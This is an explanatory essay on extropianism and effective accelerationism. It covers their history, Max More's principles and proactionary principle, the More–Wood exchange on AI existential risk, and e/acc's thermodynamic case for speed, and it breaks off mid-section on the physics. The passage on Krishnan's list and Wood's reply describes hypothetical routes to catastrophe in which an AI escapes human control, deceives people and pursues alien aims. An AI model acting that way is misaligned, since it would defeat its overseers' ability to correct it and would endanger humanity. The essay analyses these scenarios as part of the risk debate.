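# Extropianism and effective accelerationism: should AI speed human enhancement?

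## Who the extropians and the accelerationists are

Extropianism and effective accelerationism are movements whose members want technology to advance quickly and distrust attempts to slow it. The philosopher Max More founded extropianism in California in the late 1980s. Extropians hold that people should use technology to extend their intelligence, health and lifespan without fixed limits. Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", began on Twitter in 2022. Its followers want AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible, and some of its founders expect intelligence to leave the human body behind. Neither has been a mass movement, but people who took part in them now argue on both sides of the dispute over how fast to build AI.

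### The basic terms

Extropianism is a branch of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for humanity staying human while realising new possibilities, but its modern meaning dates from a 1990 essay by More. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More recalls that he meant philosophies that seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form. Acceleration was therefore part of the programme three decades before the term "e/acc" appeared.

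Human enhancement means raising someone's abilities or lifespan above the normal healthy level. A drug that restores a failing memory is a treatment, while one that gives a healthy student a better memory than anyone has ever had would be an enhancement. Transhumanists think enough enhancement would eventually produce posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them, with abilities far beyond any present person's. The word covers both a person who has changed almost beyond recognition and a machine that was never a person, and much of the later argument depends on which of the two a writer means.

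Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. The idea of superintelligence predates both movements. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine, which could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Many writers now speak of "the singularity", a term that the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge spread with a 1993 paper. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, quotes both men and adds that transhumanists disagree about whether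 such a sudden change is likely.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers, or humanity, intend. A badly aligned system can still be very capable, and so very good at doing something nobody wanted. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a lesser disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The people most worried about AI fear that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would pose such a risk.

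### The extropians

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. As a student he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics company that stores bodies or brains at very low temperature after death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He moved to Los Angeles in 1987 for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California, and in 1990 he legally changed his surname to More as a reminder "always to improve, never to be static".

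In Los Angeles, More met Tom W. Bell, another graduate student, who wrote under the name T. O. Morrow. Bell coined the word "extropy" in 1988 as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. The two men used it to mean a living or organised system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve, not a measurable physical quantity. The first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, came out in August or September 1988 in fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000). It covered life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and alternative social systems. Two years later, More set out the movement's values in the first version of his Extropian Principles.

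The magazine grew into an organisation, the Extropy Institute, founded in 1990 according to its own letters and in 1992 according to Bostrom. The group started a mailing list in 1991, began holding conferences in 1994 and launched a website in 1996, which absorbed the paper magazine a year later. Wired, the technology magazine, brought the group to a wider public in October 1994 with Ed Regis's profile "Meet the Extropians".

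The institute was still tiny when the journalist Jim McClellan visited for the British newspaper the Observer. It was an office upstairs in More's apartment, and More admitted that it was barely scraping by. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people checking the mailing list. He also found a special handshake, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a habit of calling death "de-animation". His portrait is affectionate and a little mocking, but he concedes at the end that he heard scientists in respectable American laboratories trading the same ideas. According to Goertzel, the magazine had several thousand subscribers by 1997.

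The mailing list mattered more than the institute did. A programmer who built a searchable archive of it in 2026, and described the work in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, counted about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The notable members in that post include:

- Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and forecaster
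- Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, the idea of building things molecule by molecule
- the economist Robin Hanson
- Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks
- Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, who all worked on digital money
- the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both became leading voices on the dangers of superintelligence

Being on the list did not make someone a convinced extropian. Bostrom, who was there, remembers the conferences and the list as a hangout for people who liked discussing the future but "were not necessarily joiners". After a writer on the history of progress remarked that the extropians seemed to have disbanded without directly accomplishing much, More replied in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that they had created Bitcoin and developed neural networks, among many other things. No one can show that extropians created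 Bitcoin, because its inventor used the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto and has never come forward. Finney was its earliest adopter, though, and people regularly propose him, Dai and Szabo as candidates. More's claim that much of today's transhumanism, and part of the argument about AI risk, passed through the list is better supported.

The group's politics caused disputes from early on. In October 1997 Bostrom (1997) told the list that extropians were, roughly, transhumanists who also believed in something like anarcho-capitalism, a market society with no state. More objected that the Principles had never included libertarianism as a defining idea, and Bostrom apologised. Still, Bostrom's remark was a fairly accurate description of the members. Three years later, Goertzel thought the vast majority of them were radical libertarians, and More had told McClellan that private owners would look after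 the air and the oceans better than anyone does now. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they meant to serve transhumanists across the political spectrum and to be more respectable to academics. Under its later name, Humanity+, it took over as the movement's main organisation.

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. Its president was the artist and designer Natasha Vita-More, who had married More ten years earlier. In *ANNOUNCE* (2006), sent to the list on 3 May, she wrote that the board considered the institute's mission "essentially completed" and had voted unanimously to close it. The members' next task was to spread More's proactionary principle, which requires anyone who wants to restrict an innovation to count the benefits forgone as well as the harms avoided. Reason noted in *Extropy Institute Closes* that transhumanism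 was by then prominent enough for the political scientist Francis Fukuyama to have called it the world's most dangerous idea.

### The effective accelerationists

Accelerationism is a family of views that call for speeding up capitalism and technology to transform society. Its best-known theorist is the British philosopher Nick Land. Effective accelerationism appeared in May 2022, in a newsletter by four people who used only their Twitter names: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. The same month, @BasedBeffJezos, whose name plays on Jeff Bezos's, introduced the movement in a tweet as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke.

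*Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, calls the label e/acc "a jab" at effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is near the top of the list. Accelerationists call such people "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Two of the founders, Jezos and Bayeslord, have nonetheless said repeatedly that they support work on alignment. They object to letting fear determine how fast technology moves.

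Events in 2023 gave the joke an audience. ChatGPT had come out late in 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed it at the start, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which executives of the leading laboratories signed. Many people in the software business found it strange that technologists were asking for limits on their own work, and e/acc gave them a way to say so.

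The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, put "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, in their online profiles. Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official, also took an interest. In October 2023 Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which several newspapers read as a statement of the same beliefs. An informal poll of e/acc followers on Twitter split about evenly between left and right, but it is weak evidence about the group's politics because anyone could join by adopting the label. Other observers found many libertarians among the followers.

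Criticism came just as fast, some of it from friends. The musician Grimes, who moves in the same circles, told the founders in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and would bring on the regulation they opposed. The columnist Ezra Klein similarly complained that October that the movement's contempt for most of society would turn people against growth. In December Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, warned against moving fast and breaking things with AI.

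That same month Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist with a doctorate in quantum machine learning who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A voice analysis by the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match, and Forbes defended the disclosure as a matter of public interest. Fortune (2023) reported that few people had known of the connection before. By 29 December Verdon was discussing both identities on the Lex Fridman Podcast. *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* introduces him as the creator of the movement. He also runs a company, Extropic, which is trying to build AI hardware that uses physical processes directly to compute. Its name shares a stem with More's word. Critics such as the philosopher Émile Torres treat the two movements as parts of a single tradition.

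### How active they are in late 2026

The extropians' mailing list has outlasted their institute by twenty years. It moved to a new platform after technical trouble, and one member who posted before and after the move insists that it is the same list with many of the same people. The searchable archive holds about 256,000 messages, including those sent after the move. In April 2026 members were still using the list to discuss whether AI progress would slow (Clark (2026), in *Human extinction outlook*). More writes a newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, which in 2025 included a post titled "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", a title that does not sound accelerationist.

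By 2026 the extropians were a small circle of old friends who no longer agreed about AI. On 9 January that year More, Vita-More, Yudkowsky and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, all veterans of the old list, met online to debate it. Vita-More complained in her invitation, *AI and Human Change* (2025), that the subject had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration". Yudkowsky, once the keenest of the young extropians on building a machine smarter than people, now argued that if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods, everyone will die. More replied that everyone alive is already dying of old age, and that AGI could help. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report by an openly pro-AI writer, likened the evening to a revival festival, with the same people discussing the same questions as in the late 1990s.

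The size of e/acc is harder to judge, since it consists mostly of a label and the people who use it. Its leading figures still promote it. In August 2025 Andreessen discussed its roots in thermodynamics on a podcast (Andreessen and Ellis (2025), in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*). In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview that appears to date from July 2026, Verdon debates a pause in AI development for a documentary film, *Machine God*. Some of the movement's effort has probably gone into ordinary politics. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, several technology executives and investors welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation, and Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name.

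Members of both movements have wanted powerful AI soon and have been willing to imagine a future that belongs to something other than present-day humans. They differ on whom AI should benefit. Max More wants longer and better lives for people who already exist, and sees AI as one of several tools for getting them. Verdon and his co-founders put the growth of intelligence and energy use first, in whatever body or machine it happens. This difference does not hold for everyone linked to the two movements. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom Goertzel calls an extropian hero, said in 1993 that people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket", and that this did not much matter. Yudkowsky and other critics would not hurry AI either to improve human beings or to produce intelligence of any kind.

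## The extropian case for enhancement and for AI

Max More began in the late 1980s with a case for improving human beings, and AI came into it as one of the means. He wrote the underlying values down for the movement as a short list, which he revised several times. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, set out seven:

1. Perpetual Progress. Seek more intelligence, more wisdom and an indefinite lifespan, and keep removing the political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on them.
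2. Self-Transformation. Improve yourself morally, intellectually and physically, through your own effort and through technology. Try to change other people only by example and persuasion.
3. Practical Optimism. Expect good results and work for them. More contrasts this with faith, which he thinks makes people passive, because they wait for God, the state or even extraterrestrials to solve their problems.
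4. Intelligent Technology. Use science to get past the limits that biology and culture have handed down, and treat it as a means to a better life.
5. Open Society. Protect free speech, experiment and the rule of law, and oppose central control, including control by experts.
6. Self-Direction. Decide for yourself whether and how to change, and take responsibility for the result.
7. Rational Thinking. Keep every belief open to criticism, your own included.

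The politics of the extropian principles softened over time. Max More's 1995 version had five principles, including Spontaneous Order, the idea that good social arrangements grow out of voluntary exchange without a planner. He named the free market as its embodiment, and he listed democracy with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as systems that people were evolving away from. In 1998 he replaced this principle with Open Society, which several kinds of government could satisfy. By 2003 the heading had become "Open Society — Information and Democracy", in the text that Cordeiro's *The Principles of Extropy* reprints. Bostrom described extropians in 1997 as something like anarcho-capitalists. More objected, but the 1995 text gave Bostrom's description a good deal of support.

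Max More wrote that the Principles were not absolute truths or universal values, only the attitudes of people who call themselves extropians, and that the Principles endorsed no particular technology. Under Intelligent Technology he added, "We do not pursue technological advance for its own sake." On this view, faster computers are worth having if they make somebody's life better. More disagrees here with accelerationists such as Verdon, though they may agree about regulation.

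### From "may" to "ought"

More never laid out a formal argument for enhancement, but his writings supply one with four steps:

1. More intelligence, better health and a longer life are good for whoever has them.
2. The limits that evolution set on these goods have no moral authority.
3. Technology can remove those limits.
4. So people should remove them.

More told Ray Kurzweil, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), that he started from a dissatisfaction with how limited human beings are in wisdom, emotion and physical ability. He thinks death is bad because it ends a person's chances to experience, create and improve, not because it is a bad condition to be in, since nobody is left to be in it. That reasoning supports a longer life whenever the extra years would be worth living. Most people would grant this for a healthy extra decade, but fewer would for an extra thousand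 years. Enhancing intelligence is harder to justify, because part of the value of intelligence lies in having more of it than other people.

For the second step, More writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that human nature has no "claim on our allegiance". Natural selection blindly favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it made them happy or wise. He made the same complaint in "A Letter to Mother Nature". The point is sound, but it only removes an objection. If evolution has no authority, the fact that a limit is natural is no reason to keep it or to remove it. More seems to have noticed this. In 1998 he spoke of transcending "natural" limits, and in 2003 he changed the phrase to qualities that are "natural" but harmful and confining. With the added words, someone has to show that a limit does harm before removing it counts as progress. Ageing passes that test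 easily, but it is much less clear that forgetting things or needing other people would.

The third step is a forecast. More calls progress possible and desirable but not inevitable, and he warns that the same technologies could cause great damage.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that people may enhance themselves, not that anyone ought to. More's own wording shifts between the two claims. In 1998 he left each person to decide "in what ways to change or to stay the same", and called coercion unacceptable even for the person's own good. In the abstract of his 2009 conference talk *Hyperagency and Hope*, he describes overcoming unchosen natural limits as an "imperative" at the centre of transhumanism.

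The imperative is easiest to defend as advice. A woman who wants to live to 150 has a reason to support whatever would get her there, but a neighbour who doesn't want to live that long does not. A moral duty to enhance oneself would be far harder to establish, and it would fit poorly with Self-Direction. In politics, extropians mostly need the claim that nobody should stop an adult who wants to enhance herself. This follows once we add the premise about liberty that More supplies under Open Society, but it gives governments and companies no reason to speed up the technology. For that, More needs a stronger claim, for instance that letting people die of ageing when we could prevent it is as bad as letting them die of an infection.

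Whether an extropian can say this depends on her ethics, and More concedes that transhumanists disagree about ethics. He says many of the early extropians based their morality on virtue, while some prominent transhumanists since then have been utilitarians. For the first group, the "ought" describes an admirable way to live and settles little about policy. A utilitarian can conclude that society should speed up enhancement, but she would have to drop that conclusion if a slower route saved more lives in the end. I think this is the weak point in the extropian case for speed.

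### A posthuman synthesis

The 1998 text lists AI among many technologies that More expected to speed the transformation, including genetic engineering, links between nerves and computers, virtual reality, migration off the planet and molecular nanotechnology, and gives it no special rank. More explains its purpose under Intelligent Technology, where he writes that people will develop alongside the products of their own minds, "finally integrating our intelligent technology into ourselves in a posthuman synthesis". The result should amplify human abilities and extend human freedom. He also asks for tools that suit people, so that people don't have to adapt to their tools.

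So AI starts as a tool, becomes a partner and ends up as part of the user, without anyone handing the world over to it. More allows that a mind could survive the gradual replacement of its neurons with synthetic parts, a question he had studied in his work on personal identity, so he sees no point at which a person would have to stop.

A reader who took only certain other passages could conclude that machines replacing humans would be progress. In the same document More calls humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". The ten books he recommends first include *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, the roboticist who did not much mind people being left behind, though More warns that listing a book does not imply full agreement with it. He also reports that transhumanists typically judge moral status by a being's mental qualities, whatever its species or material.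 The principle of Self-Direction rules out replacing humans who have not agreed to it, but the other principles do not.

The synthesis also depends on timing, because people can build AI into themselves only if brain-machine interfaces keep pace with AI. Max More named both technologies in 1998 without saying which had to come first. If AI arrives decades before good brain interfaces, it may no longer depend on people by the time they can merge with it.

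### The proactionary principle

More's answer to dangers of this kind is a procedure for deciding when to restrict a technology. It came out of the Vital Progress Summit, an online conference that the Extropy Institute held in 2004, whose keynote participants included Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. More credits the discussion there in *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft he posted for public comment. A 2008 post with the same title on his blog, Strategic Philosophy, summarises the principle in one sentence, saying that progress "should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open".

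The working version has ten rules, although the introduction to *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) gives the number as nine. For example, suppose a company has a pill that early trials suggest will slow ageing, and a regulator proposes to ban sales until the company completes a five-year trial and obtains a licence.

| Rule | What it demands | The pill |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Whoever wants a restriction must justify it | The regulator must show that the licence is worth having |
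| Objectivity | Use explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and a devil's advocate | Publish the estimates of benefit and harm, and appoint someone to attack them |
| Comprehensiveness | Compare all reasonable options, including inaction, and count lost opportunities | Count the years of life that people lose while they wait |
| Openness | Consider everyone affected | Hear from people in their seventies as well as from doctors and the company |
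| Simplicity | Use no more complicated a method than the case needs | Keep the review short |
| Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | Ageing certainly kills; an undiscovered side effect may not exist |
| Symmetrical treatment | Weigh natural and technological risks alike | A death from old age counts as much as a death from the pill |
| Proportionality | Restrict only where harm is both likely and severe, and only as far as it warrants | A register of users might do the job of a ban |
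| Prioritisation | Favour human health over the environment, near threats over distant ones, and lasting harm over passing harm | Worry about heart failure before nausea |
| Renewal | Fix a time to reconsider | Review the ban after two years |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people would take the pill and that, if it works, each year on it adds a tenth of a year to a user's life. A five-year delay would then lose five million years of life. Suppose also that a hidden defect, if there is one, would kill one user in a hundred over the same five years, and that each victim would lose fifteen years. That is 100,000 deaths and 1.5 million years of life. If the pill has a 40% chance of working and a 10% chance of being defective, the expected loss is two million years from waiting and 150,000 from selling it now, so the licence is a bad idea. With the two probabilities swapped,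 the expected losses are 500,000 and 600,000 years, and the licence is narrowly worth having.

More's principle requires a regulator to count the two million, which a regulator thinking only about dangerous drugs might leave out. But the verdict depended entirely on two probabilities, and the best way to learn them is the trial that the company would like to skip. The principle can accommodate this, since More wants all the alternatives considered, and a supervised sale that collects the same data might be better than either a ban or unrestricted sale. His 2008 revision also added a rule on respecting diversity in values, which would let people make their own informed trade-offs where feasible. For example, an eighty-year-old might reasonably take a risk that a thirty-year-old should refuse.

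In a published talk, More (2006) put objectivity first and told decision-makers not to let popular fear govern them, while admitting that this is a lot to ask. The rules are not quite neutral, though. Symmetrical treatment suggests a plain comparison of drawbacks and benefits, but the first rule puts the burden of proof on one side, which often decides the matter when evidence is thin.

The problem is worse for superintelligence, because the rules conflict. Human extinction caused by AI would be a hypothetical threat, so it ranks behind proven ones under triage. Proportionality allows restrictions only when a harm is severe and has "significant probability". Yet the rule on prioritisation favours the measure with the highest expected value and gives extra weight to irreversible harm, which extinction is. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. An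 official following More's rules could dismiss the 1% as insignificant and do nothing, or take strong action because of the expected deaths, and the text would support either choice.

### Precaution at its strongest

More designed his principle to replace the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. In *The Proactionary Principle* he argues that people who apply the older rule assume the worst case, overlook natural dangers, treat regulation as harmless and ignore the benefits of technology. He adds that it puts the burden of proof on innovators and departs from the common law, under which people pay for harms they cause in proportion to how foreseeable those harms were. He thinks that if people had applied it widely in the past, they would not have had chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

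This is a fair criticism of the strongest wordings. More quotes one, without attribution, that would forbid any technology its makers cannot prove harmless, a test almost nothing could pass. He acknowledges that milder versions exist. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, and it rules out only the use of scientific uncertainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective measures against them.

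The best case for precaution starts from that milder version and an asymmetry between mistakes. A society that mistakenly delays a good technology loses the benefits for a while and can then change its mind, but if it releases a technology that destroys it, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. The 2023 paper *Big bang, low bar* applies this argument to AI.

The title of *Big bang, low bar* (2023) refers to the rule that the greater the possible damage, "the lower the bar needs to be for taking a risk seriously". Taking a risk seriously can mean studying it, insuring against it or slowing down, and need not mean a ban.

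Kevin Kelly, the writer and former editor of Wired, restates More's reply on his blog, The Technium. He argues that inaction also has unintended effects, and that in a fast-changing world its harms may stay hidden for a long time. He is right, and this is a strong argument against delaying the pill, which at worst would cause a scandal and many deaths before being withdrawn from sale. A defender of the Rio wording could accept most of More's reasoning about the pill. But the argument applies poorly to a technology that at worst would kill everyone.

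### The 2023 essay and David Wood's reply

More applied his approach to AI in "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", an essay from 2023, the year of the open letter calling for a pause. He argued that people frightened by AI were overlooking how much good it could do. He objected that precautionary regulation forbids trial and error and so prevents people from learning. He also listed obstacles between present AI and a catastrophe.

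David Wood, a British futurist and an old ally, publicly disagreed that June. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) wanted the benefits of advanced AI as much as More did, but thought the essay left readers with a choice between stopping and rushing. He compared the situation to that of travellers who see a fertile valley across a dangerous river. They could give up or plunge in, but they could also look for a place to build a bridge, which Wood calls responsible development.

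His second objection was about arithmetic. More had cited the essayist Rohit Krishnan's list of eight things that must all be true before AI could destroy humanity. The AI must have real intelligence, act as an agent, be able to affect the world, escape control, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. The product of eight probabilities is usually small. If each is 50%, the product is 0.4%. Wood replied that AI could lead to catastrophe in many ways, such as through bad design, hacking, an environment its makers did not foresee or a clash with other AIs. Each separate route adds to the probability of catastrophe.

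Both calculations are legitimate, and the disagreement is about which one describes the world. The chances of the steps along a single route to catastrophe multiply, while the chances of separate routes roughly add. Wood's own model combines the two, since he expects a catastrophe to need adverse developments in at least two of his factors. If there are four such developments, each independent and with a one-in-five chance, the probability of a disaster is 0.16% if it needs all four and 18% if any two are enough.

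Krishnan's small answer comes from the guesses as much as from the method, since multiplying eight conditions at 90% each gives 43%. The conditions are also linked, because an agent with alien aims that wants to stay out of human control has a motive to deceive. Some of them look unnecessary. A dangerous AI would not have to be unique, since a thousand copies would hardly be safer than one, and it would not have to improve itself if it were already powerful enough.

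More replied three days later in a comment under Wood's post. He rejected the charge of binary thinking, pointing out that his essay had proposed measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying his factors and had ended up presenting them as obstacles to disaster instead. He accepted that Wood's additive approach "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks, but still thought a list of obstacles mostly suited the narrower scenario in which AI kills everyone. His concession therefore leaves out the scenario where the choice between adding and multiplying matters most.

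Wood's third point was that regulators can tell ruin, which a society does not survive, from harm, which it survives and learns from. More replied that he opposed a central department of AI, because an agency follows its own incentives and the companies it regulates may capture it. He gave America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example. He preferred to hold the makers and users of AI responsible through existing liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance. In his 2006 talk, More had warned that a global regulator might impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone, and had suggested industry standards and published scorecards instead.

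Liability works well for the pill. A company that must pay for the deaths it causes has a reason to test, and no official has to guess in advance whether the pill is safe. Liability works less well as the possible damage grows, because a company can lose no more than it owns and so has no extra financial reason to prevent disasters larger than that. After an extinction, no courts would be left to enforce liability. Compulsory insurance would help with disasters of intermediate size if insurers could price the risk. For the most extreme disasters, More would need some rule that operates before the harm, and his worry about captured agencies is a reason to design that rule carefully rather than omit it.

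Wood (2026) argues in *Removing the pressure to rush* that funding experiments to lengthen the lives of middle-aged mice would reduce the danger from AI, because if people saw another route to a longer life, fewer would feel they had to gamble on AI arriving in time.

### A surge instead of a singularity

More has always been less enthusiastic about speed than the movement's reputation suggests. He told an interviewer years ago that the idea of the singularity seemed "a little bit too 'singular'" because it assumes that many technologies take off together. According to 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he thought a "Surge" was more likely, and that it might trail off.

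More returned to the subject in 2025 with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. He argues that economic, organisational, legal and psychological obstacles would slow a singularity. Factories took a long time to make good use of electricity, and offices were slow to gain much from personal computers, because they had to reorganise their work first. Software for sharing sales leads fails if the salespeople do not trust one another. Superintelligent machines would have to fit into the same economy and work with the same people. He also doubts that human-level AI would quickly become far more intelligent, since thinking faster is different from being able to solve harder problems.

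More went further in a conversation that his old friend Giulio Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More*. More doubts that large language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the near future, and he expects regulation and culture to hold adoption to a slow S-shaped curve. Prisco has moved the other way, from finding the extropians' timetables unrealistic to expecting rapid progress.

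More did acknowledge that AI was helping with mathematical proofs. By late 2026 AI systems had gone on to prove famous open problems, which counts against his doubts about what the models can do. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because a computer can check a proof in hours, while a trial of an anti-ageing drug must run long enough for people to age.

If these brakes do slow AI's effects, both sides of More's 2023 argument weaken. The dangers would arrive more slowly, leaving more time for correction, but the benefits would also be delayed, so a pause of a few years would deprive people now alive of less than he implied. He can still argue, as he did to Yudkowsky in January 2026, that AGI could help against ageing, but he does not seem to be counting on it for himself or his generation. He told Prisco that anyone interested in the future should treat biostasis, his name for cryonics,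 as "Plan A", because the breakthroughs may come too late.

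## The accelerationist case from physics and markets

Effective accelerationists start from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, and bring people into the argument late, whereas Max More starts from people. Verdon published the argument in his newsletter on 10 July 2022 under his Twitter name, Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) move from the origin of life to the case against regulating AI in a few dozen bullet points, which they describe as "quickly put together".

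### From the origin of life to the free market

The argument starts from uncontroversial physics about free energy, which is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight, sugar or petrol. Entropy, or disorder, rises as free energy turns into waste heat. A living thing stays organised by taking in free energy and giving off heat, which makes its surroundings more disordered.

The founders of e/acc also make a much stronger claim, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy. They credit the idea to Jeremy England, a physicist then at MIT, who calls the process dissipative adaptation.

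The founders build the rest of their argument on that claim. Living things replicate because two organisms use up free energy faster than one, so evolution is a special case of dissipative adaptation. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. A plant species may need thousands of generations to adapt to drought, while a farmer who notices a pattern in the weather can store grain this year. People form companies and states, which the founders call "meta-organisms", and these compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources towards the organisations most useful to civilisation, so the founders conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

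The argument concludes that effective accelerationists have a duty to follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation grow, find more energy and use it. On this view, regulation gets in the way because it reduces the variety from which markets choose. The founders add that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological bodies.

### What comes from Nick Land

A footnote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism as a self-reinforcing process in which profits buy better machines, which bring more profits. He thought this process was turning into an artificial intelligence that would have no use for people, and in his 1994 essay "Meltdown" he predicted that nothing human would survive the near future.

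Verdon still holds the central idea. In his July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, host of the Manifold podcast, he called himself "Landian" and said capitalism was equivalent to an AI algorithm. He also uses "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle at Warwick for a fiction that makes itself come true. Verdon thinks people who dwell on AI catastrophe make it more likely. He says they described human-level AI so vividly that the heads of AI companies saw it as a valuable product and set out to build it.

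Verdon has a point about the history, since the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a reason for starting a laboratory. But expecting a disaster can also help prevent it, as when someone who worries about fire buys a smoke alarm. He would need to show that fear of AI has mostly produced dangerous AI and few precautions.

Land promised people nothing, and the process he described needed no supporters. Verdon and his co-founders turned his bleak forecast into an optimistic programme, with a duty to take part and a promise of longer lives and greater wealth. The programme is more appealing but less consistent, because a process that runs by itself doesn't need a movement to help it. And if people can speed it up, they can presumably also steer it or slow it down.

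### Andreessen's manifesto and Verdon's current view

In a March 2023 audio discussion on Twitter, the founders told Andreessen that they wanted to contribute to the "techno-capital machine" and not give the keys to "a few hall monitors", according to the transcript in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). That October, Andreessen used the phrase "techno-capital machine", which he credited to Land, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He also listed Jezos among the "patron saints of techno-optimism", a label that Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) repeats.

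The manifesto relies much more on economics than on physics. Andreessen argues that markets and technology reinforce each other and produce abundance, and that no central planner could gather enough knowledge to do as well. He wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it a thousandfold. He thinks slowing AI would let people die whom AI could have saved, and he calls such deaths a form of murder. Unlike Land, he insists that markets and technology serve people. A reader could accept all of this and still reject the "will of the universe", because Andreessen wants energy for the sake of the people who use it, which puts him closer to More than to Verdon on that question.

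Verdon's account has changed since 2022. He now measures progress by the Kardashev scale, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. He considers the total intelligence of civilisation the ultimate good, and calculates it by multiplying civilisation's power supply by the intelligence it gets from each watt. His company hopes to increase intelligence per watt ten-thousandfold.

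This fits awkwardly with the founding argument. A computer that does the same computation with a ten-thousandth of the energy produces a ten-thousandth of the entropy. By the 2022 standard, that is a step backwards unless its owners use the saved energy for much more computing. They may well do so, but then Verdon's real aim is intelligence, and dissipation is only a side effect.

In 2026 Verdon also spoke more about persistence, the ability of a system to keep itself going, and cited the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In Friston's theory, organisms minimise a different "free energy", a statistical quantity that limits how much their sensations surprise them. Verdon wants civilisation to capture as much thermodynamic free energy as possible. He says the two go together and that he is working on papers about this with people from Friston's school, but the shared name is not evidence for his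 claim.

### What the physics shows

The claim about what the universe favours goes back to a relation that the chemist Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s. An ice cube melts in warm tea, and nobody ever sees the tea cool a puddle back into an ice cube. The Crooks relation gives the odds exactly. If a process releases an amount of heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, then

probability of the reverse path ÷ probability of the forward path = e^(−Q/kT),

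where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If a process releases 10 units of heat, measured in kT, its reverse is about 22,000 times less likely. At 50 units the reverse is practically impossible.

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves. Start with one replicator and wait a short time t. The chance that it has made a copy is about g × t, where g is its growth rate. The chance that a new copy has fallen back into the exact ingredients it came from is about d × t, where d is the decay rate. Comparing the two gives a minimum for the total entropy that one replication produces, counted in units of k:

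total entropy produced ≥ ln(g/d).

The population grows at the rate g − d. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that the minimum entropy production is zero when g equals d, and reasonably concludes that net growth always produces entropy.

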